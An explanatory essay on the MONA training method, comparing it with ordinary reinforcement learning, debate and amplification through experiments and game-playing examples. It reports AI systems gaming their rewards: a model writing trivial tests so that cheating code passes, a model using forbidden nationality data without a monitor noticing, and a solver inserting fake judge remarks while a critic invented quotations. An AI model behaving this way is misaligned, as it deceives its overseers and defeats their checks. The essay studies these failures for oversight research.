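$$a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \dots \to s_j \to r_j$$

In MONA, the only utilities for a decision are its immediate reward $r_i^I$ and its approval reward $r_i^A$, and no causal path from the decision to either one passes through a later state. Easy tests still make it easier for a program to score well, but the program's score no longer counts toward training the test-writing decision.

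The theorem describes what the training objective rewards, not what a trained network will do. The agent also still has an incentive to control the approval itself, for example by convincing a human evaluator that a bad action will turn out well.

### A model that writes its own tests

Farquhar and colleagues tried the programming task on Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. They started from a public collection of simple Python exercises, but many had incorrect tests or wording that expert programmers couldn't interpret. The team used a larger Gemini model to help rewrite the exercises and add new ones. To remove ambiguous problems, they generated 20 solutions to each, grouped the solutions by which tests they passed, and kept a problem only if one group was clearly the largest. This left 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. Each had 10 to 20 tests, which the team used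 to calculate the ground-truth score.

Every episode had two steps.

| Step | Main reward | Adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Write ten tests | A fixed copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash gives each test 1 if its input is valid and its expected output correct, 0.3 if only one of these holds and 0 if neither does, then averages the scores. | A bonus for supplying the right number of tests and a penalty for bad formatting. The total counts for a tenth of its value. |
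| Write the program | The share of the model's own tests that the program passes. | A penalty of 0.002 per character, and a score of −1 if the program crashes the testing software. |

Neither reward measures whether the tests cover the whole problem. The length penalty typically ranged from 0.2 to 1, so it could cancel a perfect score on the tests, although Farquhar and colleagues call it small. The penalty gave the model an extra incentive to write tests that a very short program could pass.

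Gemini 1.5 Flash had already been trained so much on similar problems that further RL wouldn't have improved it. To give RL something to improve, Farquhar and colleagues told the model in its prompt that it was a bad programmer whose task was to write an incorrect solution. Early in training, the model returned the larger of two numbers when a problem required the smaller. Without this prompt, the model still learned the hack with ordinary RL but not with MONA, though with MONA it didn't learn anything new either. The researchers believe the prompt affected exploration and learning in subtle ways.

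They trained the model with ordinary RL and with MONA, using ten random seeds for each and the same rewards. After 300 to 400 training steps, both versions made fewer obvious mistakes, but their tests had begun to differ. One problem asked for a function that capitalises the first and last letter of every word. The ordinary RL model tested it only on single words and an empty string. The MONA model also tested whole sentences, single letters and a string containing only a space. Both sets of tests included some incorrect expected outputs.

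By about 500 steps, the model trained with ordinary RL had learned to cheat. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA model called Python's sorting function, which added eight characters to the program and lowered its score by 0.016 points. Later in training, the ordinary RL model settled on repeating one test and returning a constant.

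Ordinary RL achieved the higher observed reward, but MONA achieved the higher ground-truth score, so choosing a model by its training reward would have selected the worse programmer. Models tried the hack during training under both methods, but only ordinary RL reinforced it. In a simple grid world, MONA also removed a hack from an agent that started out using it.

The experiment isolates the effect of the backward flow well, since nothing else differed between the two methods. It is less informative about how MONA would perform with a model more capable than its evaluator. Only the model in training received the "bad programmer" prompt, so the evaluator was the stronger of the two, as one of the researchers acknowledges in a comment. He would bet on a similar result with a less capable evaluator, because checking whether a single test is valid and correct is fairly easy. Other researchers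 can't repeat the experiment exactly, because the training procedure includes proprietary details.

### What the grader noticed

Filan asked why training with MONA led to better tests, since ten copies of a correct test are all correct and a grader that checks only correctness should give them full marks.

Lindner answered that the grader probably gave higher scores to thorough tests, even though its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. He thinks this is the main reason the model trained with MONA avoided the trivial tests, but his team never ran a version that rewarded correctness alone. With such a reward, he said, MONA wouldn't push the model toward thorough or trivial tests, so the result would depend on which kind it already tended to write. Filan wasn't sure those would be thorough, since trivial tests are the shortest and easiest to write.

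Lindner defended the grader as a realistic stand-in for a person who can't judge tests perfectly but finds it odd to see the same one ten times. The grader's preference can't explain the difference between the two methods, since the agent trained with ordinary RL cheated under the same grader. But the preference does matter to MONA, which needs the evaluator to rate a hack's opening step at least slightly below an honest one. The evaluator doesn't have to recognise the hack or work out where it leads. In the earlier example, a preference of 0.01 was enough for MONA and far too small for ordinary RL. If the grader had rated the two kinds of test equally, MONA would not have favoured the thorough ones.

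Lindner expects that preparations for a hack will usually look strange to people and so receive lower ratings. That seems reasonable for ten identical tests, but nobody has shown how often it holds for the preparations of a much more capable agent.

### A forbidden attribute in loan decisions

The second language-model experiment tested whether a monitor could keep a model from using information its designers had forbidden. Gemini 1.5 Flash summarised an invented loan application, then decided whether to accept it from the summary alone. A second copy of the model acted as the monitor and penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality.

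Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that cash flow, meaning whether income exceeded expenses, predicted 70% of the correct decisions, while nationality predicted all of them. A correct decision earned 1 and an incorrect one −1. A model that ignored nationality could therefore average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

MONA reached roughly that limit in five runs. Ordinary RL exceeded it, although the monitor reported almost nothing in either case. The team then changed the nationality on each application but nothing else, including the decision counted as correct. Only the ordinary RL model's performance dropped sharply, which showed that it was relying on nationality and the MONA model was not.

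In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so it rewarded mentions of nationality. The results hardly changed. They suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality before training. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary RL can teach a model to use forbidden information without a monitor detecting it, but it doesn't show that the monitor's penalty taught the model to hide it.

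MONA never rewarded the model for including useful information in the summary, yet the model made good decisions. Lindner told Filan that the applications were short and the summaries had no length limit, so the model could repeat nearly everything relevant. He expected performance to fall with long applications and short summaries unless the evaluator also rewarded useful content. He was also unsure whether a model trained with MONA would keep ignoring nationality if training on the decision step were much stronger.

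Ordinary RL doesn't always find a multi-step hack. Farquhar and colleagues also built a task in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and expected ordinary RL to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried various ways of coordinating but eventually bid up to their limits, as they did under MONA, so the comparison was inconclusive. The researchers attribute this to the longer episodes and to having two agents learn at once.

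### Cheating within a single step

MONA doesn't prevent hacks that fit inside one step. In the programming task, the model sometimes wrote a program that looked up the expected answer to each test input in a list instead of solving the problem. Even thorough tests can't prevent this if the model sees them before it writes the program. According to Lindner, it happened more often under ordinary RL, though he didn't know why. The length penalty discouraged such programs because the lists made them long, but that was an ordinary patch for a hack that people could see.

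Farquhar and colleagues argue that turning a multi-step problem into a single-step one is still progress. A single step gives the agent fewer ways to mislead the evaluator and less time to tamper with the evaluation. It also starts from a situation that the evaluator has had a chance to understand. Designers can limit the effects of each step by keeping it small. The researchers expect single-step hacks to produce mostly useless behaviour, whereas a long plan could do more serious damage.

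This argument depends on how long each step is. Lindner suggests letting an agent work for perhaps an hour before evaluating its approach, instead of waiting a day for the final result. But an hour's work by a very capable agent might be impossible to check, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that nobody knows how short the steps would need to be for such systems. Short steps also don't prevent flattery, because a flattering answer takes only one turn and human ratings already reward it.

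### When approval anticipates the payoff

An evaluator may approve the start of a multi-step hack because they correctly predict that the hack will earn a high reward but don't see what is wrong with it. Filan, drawing on an argument that the AI researcher Richard Ngo made in 2020, gives the example of an agent that sets up an unusual corporate structure. An evaluator who can't see where this leads has no particular reason to approve it, and one who sees that it will make money through shady dealing will reject it. But an evaluator who foresees the profits but not the shady dealing may approve, and MONA will then train the agent to take that step.

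Lindner agrees that this could happen but thinks it will be rare, because people who imagine how a plan would unfold will usually either miss its payoff or notice the problem. Filan replies that an agent could hand the work to another program or a company. The evaluator might be confident that the contractor would meet its target without knowing how. Delegation is common enough to make this a serious gap, and Lindner says his team has no general way to design approval that avoids it.

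### Goals that the reward did not produce

A trained model's goals may differ from the reward it received in training. A language model retains patterns of behaviour from its earlier training, and developers may deliberately give it a character. It might also learn a goal that matched the reward during training but no longer does in new situations, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation.

In their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that reasons about its own goals and chooses a single action that commits its future self to pursuing them. MONA wouldn't have rewarded the model for thinking ahead like this, but models that perform well in other respects might also tend to do it, and training could select for both. The researchers consider this a reasonable concern, but not inevitable. METR's test of o1-preview showed that a model can cheat on a task even when it has no reward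 to gain, and MONA can't remove an incentive that didn't come from the training reward.

Even without such goals, MONA offers no guarantee against multi-step hacks, because each step might look best to the evaluator and still lead to one. Farquhar and colleagues argue that stumbling on a hack is much less dangerous than searching for it, because few harmful plans look good at every step by accident. Lindner told Filan that his team had tried to prove something stronger but found no assumptions they were happy with. One possibility was to assume that agents are very unlikely to stumble into reward hacks, but that assumes much of what a guarantee would need to establish.

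## How much capability is lost, and would AlphaGo still have played move 37?

If the evaluator can't understand a brilliant plan, an agent trained with MONA has no more reason to learn it than to learn a hack. Farquhar and colleagues accept that, almost by definition, such an agent will earn less reward than one trained with ordinary RL. This didn't matter in their programming task, where the extra reward came from cheating. Go is a better test of lost capability because the reward is for winning, so an agent that earns less of it is a worse player.

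### What perfect approval would achieve

Farquhar and colleagues prove two results about how good a policy MONA can produce. Both use value functions, where $V_\pi(s)$ is the value of situation $s$ under policy $\pi$. The formulas below omit discounting.

Suppose the evaluator's approval of an action equals the value of the situation $s'$ that it leads to, assuming perfect decisions from then on. If $V_*$ stands for that value, MONA produces the policy

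$$\pi_{\text{MONA}}(s) = \arg\max_a \Big( r^I(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[V_*(s')\big] \Big)$$

This policy is optimal (Theorem C.3). The expression in brackets is the highest expected reward that any policy could collect after taking action $a$. An agent that always picks the action with the highest total never gives up expected reward, so no policy does better.

Training each action separately therefore doesn't reduce capability in itself. The loss comes from imperfect approval. Real approval will be imperfect because perfect approval would require an evaluator who knew $V_*$, and so already knew the best move in every position.

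The theorem also implies that if the environment's reward is a faulty proxy whose optimal policy is a hack, ideal approval would train the agent to carry out that hack. Filan similarly told Lindner that if approval is just the long-run value of the actual reward, MONA is the same as ordinary RL, so it recovers both the lost strategies and the cheating.

### What an expert's approval would achieve

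Theorem C.4 replaces the perfect player with a fallible expert who follows policy $\pi$. The approval for an action is now the total reward the expert would go on to earn if they took over immediately afterwards. The agent learns to choose

$$\pi_{\text{MONA}}(s) = \arg\max_a Q_\pi(s,a), \qquad Q_\pi(s,a) = r^I(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[V_\pi(s')\big]$$

The theorem is that this agent does at least as well as the expert from every situation. To see why, let the agent make one move and the expert make the rest. The agent chose the move that works best under exactly this arrangement, and the expert's own move was one of the options, so the expected result is at least $V_\pi(s)$. Now let the agent make the second move too before the expert takes over. By the same argument, the expected result can't fall. Repeating this until the agent makes every move gives

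$$V_\pi(s) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_1 + V_\pi(s_1)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_1 + r_2 + V_\pi(s_2)\big] \;\le\; \dots \;\le\; V_{\text{MONA}}(s)$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards for the agent's first two moves, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the situations that follow them.

Perfect imitation would only match the expert. Farquhar and colleagues describe imitation as a zero-step improvement and MONA as a one-step improvement. A MONA agent can make that improvement at every move, so in a game with a hundred decisions it has a hundred chances to do better than the expert.

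The theorem doesn't show how large the gain will be, and it assumes that the approval exactly equals the average result the expert would get. A real expert can only estimate that average. If they are too optimistic about some positions, the agent will learn to aim for those positions and may end up playing worse than the expert.

### A sacrifice that the expert can't follow up

Suppose a player can make a safe move or sacrifice a piece. An expert who took over would win 60% of the time after the safe move and 30% of the time after the sacrifice. But if the player followed the sacrifice with a surprising move that the expert would never play, an expert who took over from there would win 90% of the time.

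MONA compares the first moves by the expert's results, which are 0.6 for the safe move and 0.3 for the sacrifice, so the agent learns to play safe. If the agent instead starts in the position after the sacrifice, it can learn the follow-up, because that move leads to a position worth 0.9 to the expert and every other move is worth much less. The agent would then win 90% of the time after a sacrifice that it does not make, because the approval for the sacrifice is still based on the expert playing the rest of the game.

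The table gives the chance of winning for each player once training has finished, assuming that ordinary RL finds the best policy.

| Situation | Expert | Agent trained with MONA | Agent trained with ordinary RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the sacrifice, and the expert would miss the follow-up | 60% | 60% | 90% |
| After the sacrifice, and the expert would miss the follow-up | 30% | 90% | 90% |
| Before the sacrifice, and the expert never sacrifices but would find the follow-up | 60% | 90% | 90% |

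In the last row, the expert has never considered giving up the piece but would know what to do afterwards. The approval for the sacrifice is then 0.9, and MONA finds a move that the expert would not have played. MONA can find even a fifty-move plan, provided the expert could carry it out after the first surprising move. It misses a plan that needs two surprising moves when the first looks bad without the second.

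Ordinary RL doesn't find the sacrifice immediately either. If the agent plays the follow-up with probability $p$, the sacrifice wins with probability $0.3(1-p) + 0.9p$, which exceeds 0.6 only when $p$ is above one half. The agent has to keep trying the sacrifice while it still looks bad, until it has learned the follow-up. After that, training makes the sacrifice more likely, which never happens under MONA if the expert's judgement is fixed.

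The example assumes that the evaluator imagines finishing the game themselves. Farquhar and colleagues think this is probably too conservative, and would usually prefer the evaluator to predict how useful a move will be if the agent keeps playing. Such an evaluator might trust the agent to find a good follow-up to the sacrifice, but would have to do so without seeing what it is.

### How much is one step worth?

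Policy improvement is an old technique that chooses the move that works best if an existing player takes over afterwards. Tesauro and Galperin (2025), in *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, a reissue of work from the 1990s, measured its effect on backgammon programs. Their program chose each move by rollout, simulating games in which a "base player" made every later decision for both sides. This is the rule in Theorem C.4 with the base player as the expert, except that moves are evaluated by simulated games instead of anyone's judgement.

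The table shows how many points each player lost per move on about 800 test positions, according to TD-Gammon rollouts. Tesauro and Galperin estimated that the best human players would lose 0.005 to 0.006 points per move.

| Base player | Loss per move, alone | Loss per move, after one step of improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.330 | 0.131 |
| Simple network at about beginner level | 0.0665 | 0.0175 |
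| Simple network at a weak intermediate level | 0.0400 | 0.0124 |
| Simple network with a few expert features | 0.0291 | 0.0075 |
| Larger network trained by self-play | 0.0152 | 0.0032 |

The last player used shortened rollouts, which stopped after 11 steps and then used the network's own estimate of the position. It started well below the best humans and finished above them, if the estimate of human skill is right. In full games against TD-Gammon without lookahead, the beginner-level network's loss fell from 0.65 points per game to 0.02.

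These gains surprised Tesauro and Galperin, since the theory guarantees only that policy improvement does no harm. The gains are good evidence that MONA could produce an agent well above its evaluator's level, at least in a game like backgammon. The dice probably help, because nobody can rely on a long sequence of exact moves when the next roll is unknown. Fewer strong plans should therefore depend on two surprising moves.

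A person who rates moves by eye will miss most of the differences that these rollouts can detect. Competing backgammon moves often differ by only about 0.01 points, and the program needed 10,000 or more simulated games per move to separate them. The quality of the evaluator also matters a great deal. One step of improvement removed more than half of the random player's losses, but the improved player was still far worse than the beginner-level network alone.

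In *Superior Computer Chess with Model Predictive Control, Reinforcement Learning, and Rollout*, Gundawar, Li and Bertsekas (2024) found a similar effect in chess. For every legal move, their program used one chess engine to predict the opponent's reply and another to evaluate the resulting position, then played the move with the best evaluation. The combination beat the engine it was built from. With the top engine Stockfish, the margin was very large when the engine had little time per move and smaller when it had more. Looking several moves ahead improved the results somewhat further.

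They also found that the predicted opponent has to be strong, because otherwise the program may choose a disastrous move that looks good against a weak reply. A human evaluator who imagines the wrong reply could approve a bad move for the same reason. But the chess program shows little about how much capability MONA would lose with a human evaluator, because it did no training and even weak engines search ahead before they evaluate a position.

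### The dispute over move 37

Farquhar and colleagues write that move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with MONA, because the foresight behind it surprised humans. Filan, who follows computer Go closely, challenged this in his interview with Lindner.

Lee was away from the board when AlphaGo played move 37. Filan points out that when Lee came back, he thought hard about the move rather than treating it as a foolish mistake. Commentators found it unusual, but Filan says they seemed to understand it fairly well once they had seen it. He adds that modern Go programs rate it as the correct move, which isn't true of all AlphaGo's strange moves. No human would have played it, but MONA only needs an evaluator who recognises a good move when the agent tries it.

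Lindner replied that a human expert's value function probably wouldn't be high for a move so unlike human play. Filan agreed that this would be true of a 5-dan amateur, a good player who is much weaker than a professional, but thought that a top professional in March 2016 might have rated the move highly. Lindner suggested that a team of experts could debate the move before rating it. Filan then conceded that people watching the game hadn't thought it was clearly the best move. They remained sceptical, though they didn't dismiss it as a blunder.

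That concession matters because MONA favours the action with the highest rating, and a move can be reasonable even if nobody would rank it first. If a professional gave move 37 a 50% chance of winning and a conventional move 52%, training would favour the conventional move. The evaluator must also rate the move before knowing the outcome, whereas much of the admiration for move 37 came after AlphaGo had won.

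Theorem C.4 might still favour move 37, because it uses the results that experts would actually get, which may differ from what they expect. If professionals had played hundreds of games from the position after move 37 and hundreds more after the conventional alternatives, they might have won more often after move 37. It was a move for influence over the centre, and there is no obvious sign that it needed one hidden follow-up to work. Similarly, the opening split in backgammon did better in rollouts than experts expected. Nobody has played those games of Go, so it isn't clear whether professionals misjudged the position or would have been unable to exploit it.

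### A better example from the opening

Filan thinks opening theory shows the loss more clearly. Go programs overturned much of what players believed about the first moves of the game. Some of the programs' opening moves look bad, and a player can see an apparently strong reply. Then the program answers that reply with a move the player hadn't considered. After this happens twice more, the player realises that the reply wasn't so strong and that the program's opening move was better than it looked.

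This resembles the sacrifice, since the opening move depends on later moves that the expert wouldn't have played. An expert would get poor results after the opening move until they learned those later moves, so even a perfectly accurate account of their results would count against the opening move.

Filan adds that looking about ten moves ahead is often enough to reveal the point of such a move, in a game that typically lasts about 200. That is encouraging for MONA, whose evaluator is free to look ahead. But lookahead only helps if the evaluator considers the right ten moves, and in these openings people didn't consider them.

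Lindner accepts that MONA would miss some exceptionally good moves. He still expects it to reach a significantly superhuman level in Go, because people are much better at evaluating moves than at inventing them. He compares this to supervising research, where he often thinks a student's proposal is a great idea that he wouldn't have had himself. An agent trained on such reactions might become a much better researcher than he is, and better still if stronger researchers gave the feedback. He hopes MONA would be good enough for valuable work, such as automating AI safety research, at much lower risk, but he doesn't claim that it would match ordinary RL with a well-specified reward.

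The backgammon results support the idea that an agent can go well beyond its evaluator. The comparison with research proposals is weaker evidence, because proposals impress a supervisor only when their merits are clear from reading them. The supervisor would reject a proposal that only makes sense after three further discoveries, and would never learn its value.

### What AlphaGo Zero's ratings suggest

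*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go entirely by playing against itself. Its network estimates how promising each move is and who will win. A search like AlphaGo's uses these estimates to choose each move, and training adjusts the network to predict both the search's move and the winner of the game. Because the search improves on the network's own choices, this training improves the network, and the cycle repeats over millions of games. MONA with a fixed expert makes only the first such improvement, unless someone updates the evaluator between rounds.

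The researchers rated several programs on the Elo scale, where a player rated 200 points higher than an opponent wins about 75% of the time.

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which started from human games and then trained by self-play | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion Fan Hui | 3,144 |
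| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

Search adds 2,130 Elo points to AlphaGo Zero's rating. At that gap, the network alone would be expected to win fewer than one game in 100,000 against the full program. Yet it was nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan just by playing the move it rated most promising. A policy can therefore play very well without search, and a network trained with MONA could also play without it. But AlphaGo Zero's network learned from the results of self-play, which MONA would replace with an evaluator's opinion.

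Adding search to a MONA-trained network would make it stronger, but a search that optimizes for winning can find long plans that no evaluator has approved. This is harmless in Go, but with a faulty reward it could bring back the hacks that MONA prevented during training.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games from the KGS server to predict the human move and the eventual winner, and gave it the same kind of search. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within its first 24 hours of training.

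This human-trained program is probably the closest published example of a Go agent guided by human approval. Its estimate of the winner approximates the results that human players get from a position, which is what $V_\pi$ measures, and its search looks much further ahead than one move. Its defeat suggests that relying on a human value function makes a Go agent noticeably weaker. However, the researchers gave the winner prediction only a hundredth of its usual weight in training to prevent overfitting, so a network trained mainly to predict winners might have guided the search better.

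A large loss would not necessarily make the agent weak. AlphaGo Zero finished 1,446 Elo points above the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, and an earlier, smaller version of AlphaGo Zero won all 100 of its games against that program. An agent could therefore finish well over a thousand points below what ordinary RL can achieve and still play as well as the program that beat Lee, one of the best players in the world. Lindner's hope for superhuman play and the concern about lost strategies can both be justified.

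### The experiment that would measure it

None of these programs trained with MONA. Filan proposed a direct test in which the value function of a Go program about as strong as a 5-dan amateur supplies the approval. The test would measure how much stronger than 5-dan the trained agent becomes. In another version, the amateur-level program could look a few moves ahead before giving its rating.

Lindner called it a great proposal and noted that open-source versions of AlphaGo already exist, but he didn't offer to have DeepMind run it. Filan thought a graduate student could run it, perhaps with computing power donated by volunteers. Nobody seems to have published a run of this experiment, in Go or in chess.

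The most informative version would train three agents from the same starting network: one by imitating the amateur-level program, one with MONA and one with ordinary RL. Comparing their ratings would show how far one step of improvement moves an agent from imitation toward ordinary RL. Researchers could also check whether the MONA agent discovered any of the openings that programs introduced after 2016. Go has at most 361 legal moves besides passing, and a program can rate them all, so the test wouldn't depend on the agent trying a move as rare as move 37 by chance.

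A disappointing result could have two causes. The amateur-level program might be unable to follow up good moves, as in the sacrifice example, or its value function might be wrong about some positions. An agent trained on that function would learn to seek the positions it overrates. Such estimates can be very wrong, as when KataGo's gave it a near-certain win in games it was about to lose. Playing out many games from each position, as Tesauro and Galperin did, would distinguish the two causes but require far more computing.

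Since winning is a sound reward, the Go experiment would measure how much capability is lost with MONA but not how much cheating it prevents. Farquhar and colleagues used a grid world called Camera Dropbox, where both can be measured on a very small scale. The agent is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can cheat by blocking the camera with a box and then collecting the reward for both boxes.

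*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) tested agents in this world with learned approval. They did not do the task well, but they had trained for fewer than the roughly one million steps used in the original experiments. Longer training might restore the missing capability, leave it missing, or bring the hack back.

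## Can better evaluators win back the lost strategies?

An agent trained with MONA misses a good strategy when the evaluator doesn't rate the strategy's opening steps above the familiar alternatives. With a better evaluator, it would miss fewer. The evaluator would only need to recognise good strategies once an agent proposed them, not invent them. Someone who could never solve a sudoku can still check a finished one in a minute. Lindner told Filan that he finds research proposals far easier to evaluate than to come up with, and his hopes for MONA rest largely on that difference.

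Approval helps only as far as the evaluator can tell good proposals from bad ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose one in ten of an agent's proposals is good.

| Evaluator | Approves good proposals | Approves bad proposals | Good share of what it approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges fairly well | 80% | 20% | 31% |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Falls for impressive nonsense | 20% | 50% | 4% |

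An evaluator that guesses adds nothing, and one that falls for nonsense makes matters worse. Training adds to the harm because the agent learns to produce more of whatever won approval. A commenter on the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues argues that if a weak model rewards a strong one for ideas the weak model can't follow, the strong model has no incentive to produce ideas that work and will produce "impressive sounding nonsense" instead. The commenter adds that when ideas are harder to judge than to generate, the strong model is no help and the evaluator is in effect working alone.

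Another commenter asked whether MONA beats letting the evaluator choose every action. An agent trained on approval might learn to make the evaluator's own choices, impressive but useless ones, or clever ones the evaluator would have missed. One of the researchers replied that the ground-truth score rose during training in both language-model experiments, which points to the third outcome. He conceded that the rewards also included objective results, such as whether a program passed its tests, so the evaluator's opinion alone didn't produce the improvement.

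### Copies of the agent as advisers

Paul Christiano, who proposed approval-directed agents, also proposed a way to keep the evaluator from falling behind the agent. In iterated amplification, a person splits a question that is too hard into easier ones, gives each to a copy of the agent, and combines the answers. The agent then learns through training to give the combined answer directly. Copies of the improved agent help in the next round, so the person can take on harder questions.

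Christiano compared this to AlphaGo Zero, whose network learns from the better moves its search finds. In amplification, the person and the copies take the place of the search.

Amplification could help MONA recover the lost chess sacrifice. The expert rated the sacrifice at 0.3 because they would have missed the follow-up move, but the agent has learned that move. If the expert asks a copy of the agent how it would continue, the copy shows the move, and the expert can see that it leads to a position worth 0.9. The expert then rates the sacrifice higher, and the agent's chance of winning rises from 60% to 90%.

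If $\pi_0$ is the expert's policy and $V_{\pi_0}$ the results the expert would get, the rounds run as follows:

$$V_{\pi_0} \;\to\; \pi_1 \;\to\; V_{\pi_1} \;\to\; \pi_2 \;\to\; \dots$$

Each policy makes the best one-step improvement on the results of the policy before it. A plan that needs five surprising moves takes about five rounds to learn, provided training includes positions from the middle of the plan. With enough rounds, the agent reaches the policy that ordinary RL aims for.

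That helps in chess but causes problems wherever the reward is faulty. In the programming task, a copy of the agent would correctly forecast that ten easy tests lead to a high score, and an evaluator who relied on that forecast would approve the hack. To avoid this, the evaluator has to ask a better question, such as whether the tests would catch a wrong program, and act on the answer. Amplification can therefore recover strategies too long for one person to hold in mind, since different people or copies can check different parts, but it can't safely recover a strategy with a step that nobody involved can judge.

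There is little evidence that amplification works. Christiano and two colleagues tested it in 2018 on small algorithmic problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, with a short program standing in for the person. The comparison with AlphaGo Zero is encouraging but too favorable, because the rules of Go determine who won. If a person and ten copies of the model agree on a mistaken business plan, nothing comparable corrects them, and each round of training passes on any mistake the copies all share.

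### Two agents argue before a judge

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, the copies compete. Two equally capable agents argue for different answers, and a weaker judge picks the winner, which earns the reward. Each agent therefore has an incentive to expose weaknesses in the other's answer that a cooperative adviser might overlook or conceal.

The Go openings that Filan described show why this could work. One agent would defend an odd-looking opening, the other would play the reply that seems to refute it, and the first would show why the reply fails. The judge would only have to follow this one line of play to its end, rather than explore every possible continuation, because the opponent will pick the one that most damages the claim.

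Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) recount in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the debaters in the first experiments revealed information about an image that helped a limited judge classify it. Later tests often let the debaters read a text that the judge couldn't see. Debate did well in these tests, but some of the gain may have come from debaters quoting the hidden text. Experiments in which nothing is hidden are more relevant here, because an evaluator looking at move 37 can see the whole board and still not know whether the move is good.

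*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. The questions covered ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of the usual molecules). For each question, two copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 debated, one defending a true statement and the other a false one, with three turns each of up to 100 words. Participants picked a statement before and after reading the debate, and by design about half of them started with a mistaken view of the topic. For comparison, other participants questioned a single model that defended one of the statements, which was true half the time. The researchers also tested weaker language models as judges.

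| Judge | What the judge read | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One person | One-sided argument | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Group of people, weighted vote | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Debate clearly helped people, but an individual judge who had read the debate still did only a little better than the 50% expected from guessing between two statements. Training on judgments this noisy could teach an agent something over thousands of debates, but it would also reward many falsehoods. Carro and colleagues argue that the benefit carries over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that increase could easily be due to chance in their sample.

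The two language models in the table knew most of the answers beforehand and had less to gain. Elasky and colleagues offer a more specific account of when a weaker model benefits. In their experiments, a strong model wrote a program or solved an abstract visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. The judge could see the whole problem. The researchers tested five pairs of strong and weak models and scored the judge's verdicts, giving equal weight to right and wrong answers. Adding a critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points for three pairs, compared with having the judge hear only the strong model defend its answer, and made no difference for the other two.

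The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge also checked its objections. In the two critic-judge pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without testing them. Useful objections gave the judge something to verify, such as an input on which the program fails. Most of the benefit came from judges no longer accepting wrong answers. Further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

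One of the successful pairs is good evidence that judging a solution can be easier than inventing one. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the visual puzzles itself, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5%. Yet Flash's verdicts on the stronger model's answers improved by 14 points with a critic's input.

The weakest judges can do better when advisers cooperate than when they debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a procedure where two advisers work through their disagreement step by step to reach a consensus. The weakest judge did 6.3% better with this procedure than with debate, while two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. Cooperation removes the opponent who would have pointed out a shared error, so weak judges may lose this gain if the advisers have something to hide.

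*Confirmation bias* (2025) cites experiments in which judges became less accurate as a one-sided consultant became more capable, because they agreed with it more often. Farquhar and colleagues list the agent's own explanation of an action among the things an evaluator may consider. The experiments suggest that the evaluator should also hear an argument against that explanation.

### What happens when the agent trains on the verdicts

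In all these experiments the models were finished before the debate began. An agent that trains on a judge's verdicts has thousands of chances to discover what the judge falls for. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which a language model supplies the reward.)

They trained a Gemini model on competition-style maths problems, with a smaller Gemini model as the judge. The judge never saw the correct answers and didn't learn during the experiment. In the baseline, it read the solution and voted eight times on whether the answer was right, and the share of favourable votes was the solver's reward. Under debate, the model in training also played a critic that read the solution and argued against it before the judge voted. If the solver earned $r$, the critic earned $1 -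 r$.

Without a critic, the solver learned to cheat by inserting fake remarks from the judge or a critic into its solutions. About 90% of its solutions contained these remarks when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. The reward kept rising while accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy reached a higher peak and stayed there for much longer. Staying there longer matters more than peaking higher, because developers who lack the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

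| Training | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of what the model lost by training on a weak judge's opinion instead of correct answers ($(74.7 - 72.6)/(77.3 - 72.6)$).

The critic could also cheat. In early runs with no limit on length, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because length swayed the judge. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by limiting objections to 150 words. That limit also keeps an honest critic from explaining a subtle error. They think training by debate will normally produce a critic that fools the judge unless designers restrict the players. When the judge was deliberately weakened, the critic invented quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply made up for much of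 the judge's weakness.

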